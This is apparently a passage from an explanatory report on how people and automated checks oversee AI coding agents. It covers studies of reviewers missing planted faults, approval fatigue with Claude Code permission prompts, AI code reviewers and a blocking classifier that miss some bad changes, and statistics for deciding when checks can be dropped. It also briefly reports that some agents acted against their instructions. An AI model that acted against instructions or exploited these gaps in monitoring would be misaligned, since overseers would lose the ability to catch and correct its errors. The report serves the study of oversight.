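Checking every result makes sense when there are few tasks or when any error would do serious harm. It also depends on reviewers noticing errors, and recent experiments suggest that people often miss them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted fault that the automatic tests didn't catch. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

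In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required tests, for instance by running an example or asking the agent to look again. But these checks often couldn't reveal the fault. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of a fault but didn't recognise it.

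Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A trial that measured only time would have scored the faulty work higher.

The tasks were artificial and low-stakes, and the share of faults fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general detection rate. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The share fixed rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw the results of their first three tasks, so feedback may help, although practice could also explain the improvement.

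AI can also mislead experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one source seemed to. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder.

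Reviewers may be paying less attention to code than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Some of the decline could be because AI reviewers now make comments that people used to make.

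### Watching agents while they work

A person can also watch an agent and step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this is difficult, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Rare faults therefore need an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

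People who only monitor a machine also lose the skills they need to take over from it, and they usually have to take over when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators get so little practice. The same applies to the shop, where a supervisor sees one failure in every ten tasks with the old agents but only one in every 50 with the new ones.

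*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed later experiments and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A programmer who works on something else while several agents run is in this position.

A car's driving system can be too reliable for people to supervise well but not reliable enough to drive alone. With a driver-assistance system, the car steers and brakes but the driver must keep watching the road, whereas a driverless car has to deal with trouble or stop safely by itself. A driver stays alert if the assistance system needs help every ten kilometres, but if it needs help every 10,000 kilometres, the driver will probably be thinking about something else and may have only seconds to react. Many agents have an advantage over cars because they can pause and wait for an answer.

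*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

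Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for problems. This is plausible, but the data don't show how many errors these users catch. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have trusted Claude more from the start.

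People supervised complex tasks less than simple ones. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though not necessarily at the right moments.

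Asking people to approve every action doesn't solve the problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check.

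People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though some of those rejections are probably requests for small changes. A company may get better oversight by asking an employee to approve one plan instead of 50 commands.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies should design for the limits of human attention. It recommends rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important moments. It also warns of a feedback loop in which careless approvals become training data and teach later models that bad work is acceptable. The paper reviews other research and doesn't test these remedies.

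### Checking a sample

The shop can learn how good the work is by checking a random sample, but it will catch few of the failures. One person can check 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily tasks in a little over eight hours and will find, on average, one of the 20 failures.

A day without failures in the sample is weak evidence of reliability, because it happens 36% of the time at a 2% failure rate. But if an update raises the failure rate to 10%, the sample will contain five failures on average, and will contain none on only about one day in 200. Sampling is a good way to notice that an agent has become much worse. It suits work where each error costs the shop little or where staff can go back and correct earlier results, such as tagging products in a catalogue. The sample has to be random, or weighted towards expensive tasks in a known way, because staff who choose what to check may choose whatever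 is easiest.

### Checking what the agent or a second model flags

The shop could instead spend about 17 hours a day checking the 100 tasks to which its agents give the lowest confidence scores. The result depends on discrimination, the chance that a successful task gets a higher score than a failed one. The table assumes that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

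| Discrimination | Failures found among the 100 tasks, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than chance) | 2 |
| 0.57 (GPT-5.2 on τ-bench airline tasks) | 3 |
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 17 |

At a discrimination of 0.57, the shop does barely better than picking tasks at random, and good calibration can't make up for that. Rabanser and colleagues point out that good discrimination can make up for poor calibration. If the ranking is good, a firm can accept the half of the work with the highest confidence scores and check the rest, even if the stated percentages are wrong.

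A second model can also do the flagging. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models, each at three levels of effort, as reviewers of 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a recheck of every label. The best combination of model and effort accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the worst accepted 78%. Across all nine combinations, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

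An imperfect AI reviewer could still be useful to the shop. If it catches 55% of the failures and wrongly rejects 9% of the good work, it flags 11 failures and 88 good results a day, and misses nine failures. A person can check the flagged results in under 17 hours, instead of the 167 it would take to check everything. Reviews by the strongest model in the study cost about nine cents each.

The shop might do better than this, because every wrong change in the study had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55, it was also debatable whether the original request required what the stricter test checked. Shen and colleagues work on an AI review tool, so they had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

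A second model may also lack knowledge that the first one lacks. In a small test reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs, such as an error in how a program divides results into pages. For bugs that broke a convention of a particular field, such as applying a flat tax rate instead of tax brackets, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. The shop's rule for rounding taxes is a convention of this kind.

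### Checking only what nobody can undo

The shop could let agents draft, edit and test freely, and require a person's approval only before they email a customer or permanently delete a record. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. The share of tasks that need approval would be much higher, because one task can include many actions. If each task had 50 actions and the irreversible ones were spread at random, about a third of tasks would contain at least one.

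This approach works if the system can recognise irreversible actions and somebody notices the other mistakes in time to reverse them. The shop can correct a wrong bill, but only after it discovers the error. Undoing an agent's actions also doesn't always fix the problem. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

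Anthropic has automated part of this check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier blocks actions that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but notes that the other 11% would still have run. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

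### How much testing justifies dropping a check

To stop checking a kind of task, the shop needs evidence that failures are rare enough. If an agent fails each task independently with probability f, the chance that n tasks in a row succeed is

(1 − f)^n

After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting the probability of passing all n tests, (1 − f)^n, equal to 5% and solving for the failure rate f. Lijo uses this rule, which statisticians call the rule of three.

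| Success rate to demonstrate | Tests needed, with no failures | Checking time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 5 hours |
| 99% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

If the shop finds one failure, it needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to demonstrate 99.9% reliability. An agent also has to be much more reliable than that to have a good chance of passing. One with a true success rate of exactly 99.9% would get through 3,000 tests without a failure only 5% of the time, while one at 99.99% would do so 74% of the time.

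For a firm with 1,000 similar tasks a day, 500 hours of testing takes no longer than checking every task for three days. A firm with 1,000 such tasks a year would need three years to collect the same evidence. Even at 99.9% reliability, the first firm would miss an average of one failure a day if it stopped checking, so stopping makes sense only if that failure costs less than the 167 hours of checking needed to find it.

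The rule assumes that the tests resemble future work and that the checkers miss nothing. If the checkers found only 39% of faults, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the shop would need about 7,600 tests instead of 3,000. Running 300 tasks ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 independent tests, because agents often pass or fail the same task every time. The shop also has to start testing again when it changes the model. Companies reported in 2026 that some agents acted against their instructions, and average reliability figures don't cover that behavior.

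Other industries set much stricter limits for dangerous failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. They also give a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for SIL 4, the highest level in a standard for industrial safety systems, but the standard's own range for systems that rarely have to act is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

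These limits aren't directly comparable with a task success rate, because most failed tasks aren't dangerous. But suppose one in 100 of the shop's failures is serious, such as the loss of its customer records. At a 98% success rate and 1,000 tasks a day, the shop would have a serious failure every five days on average.

Nobody could demonstrate the aviation target by testing alone. The rule of three would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Safety engineers also analyse how each part can fail, and the FAA requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. Developers can't yet analyse a language model this thoroughly, so a company that wants an agent to do dangerous work unchecked has to rely mainly on testing and on restricting what the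 agent can do.
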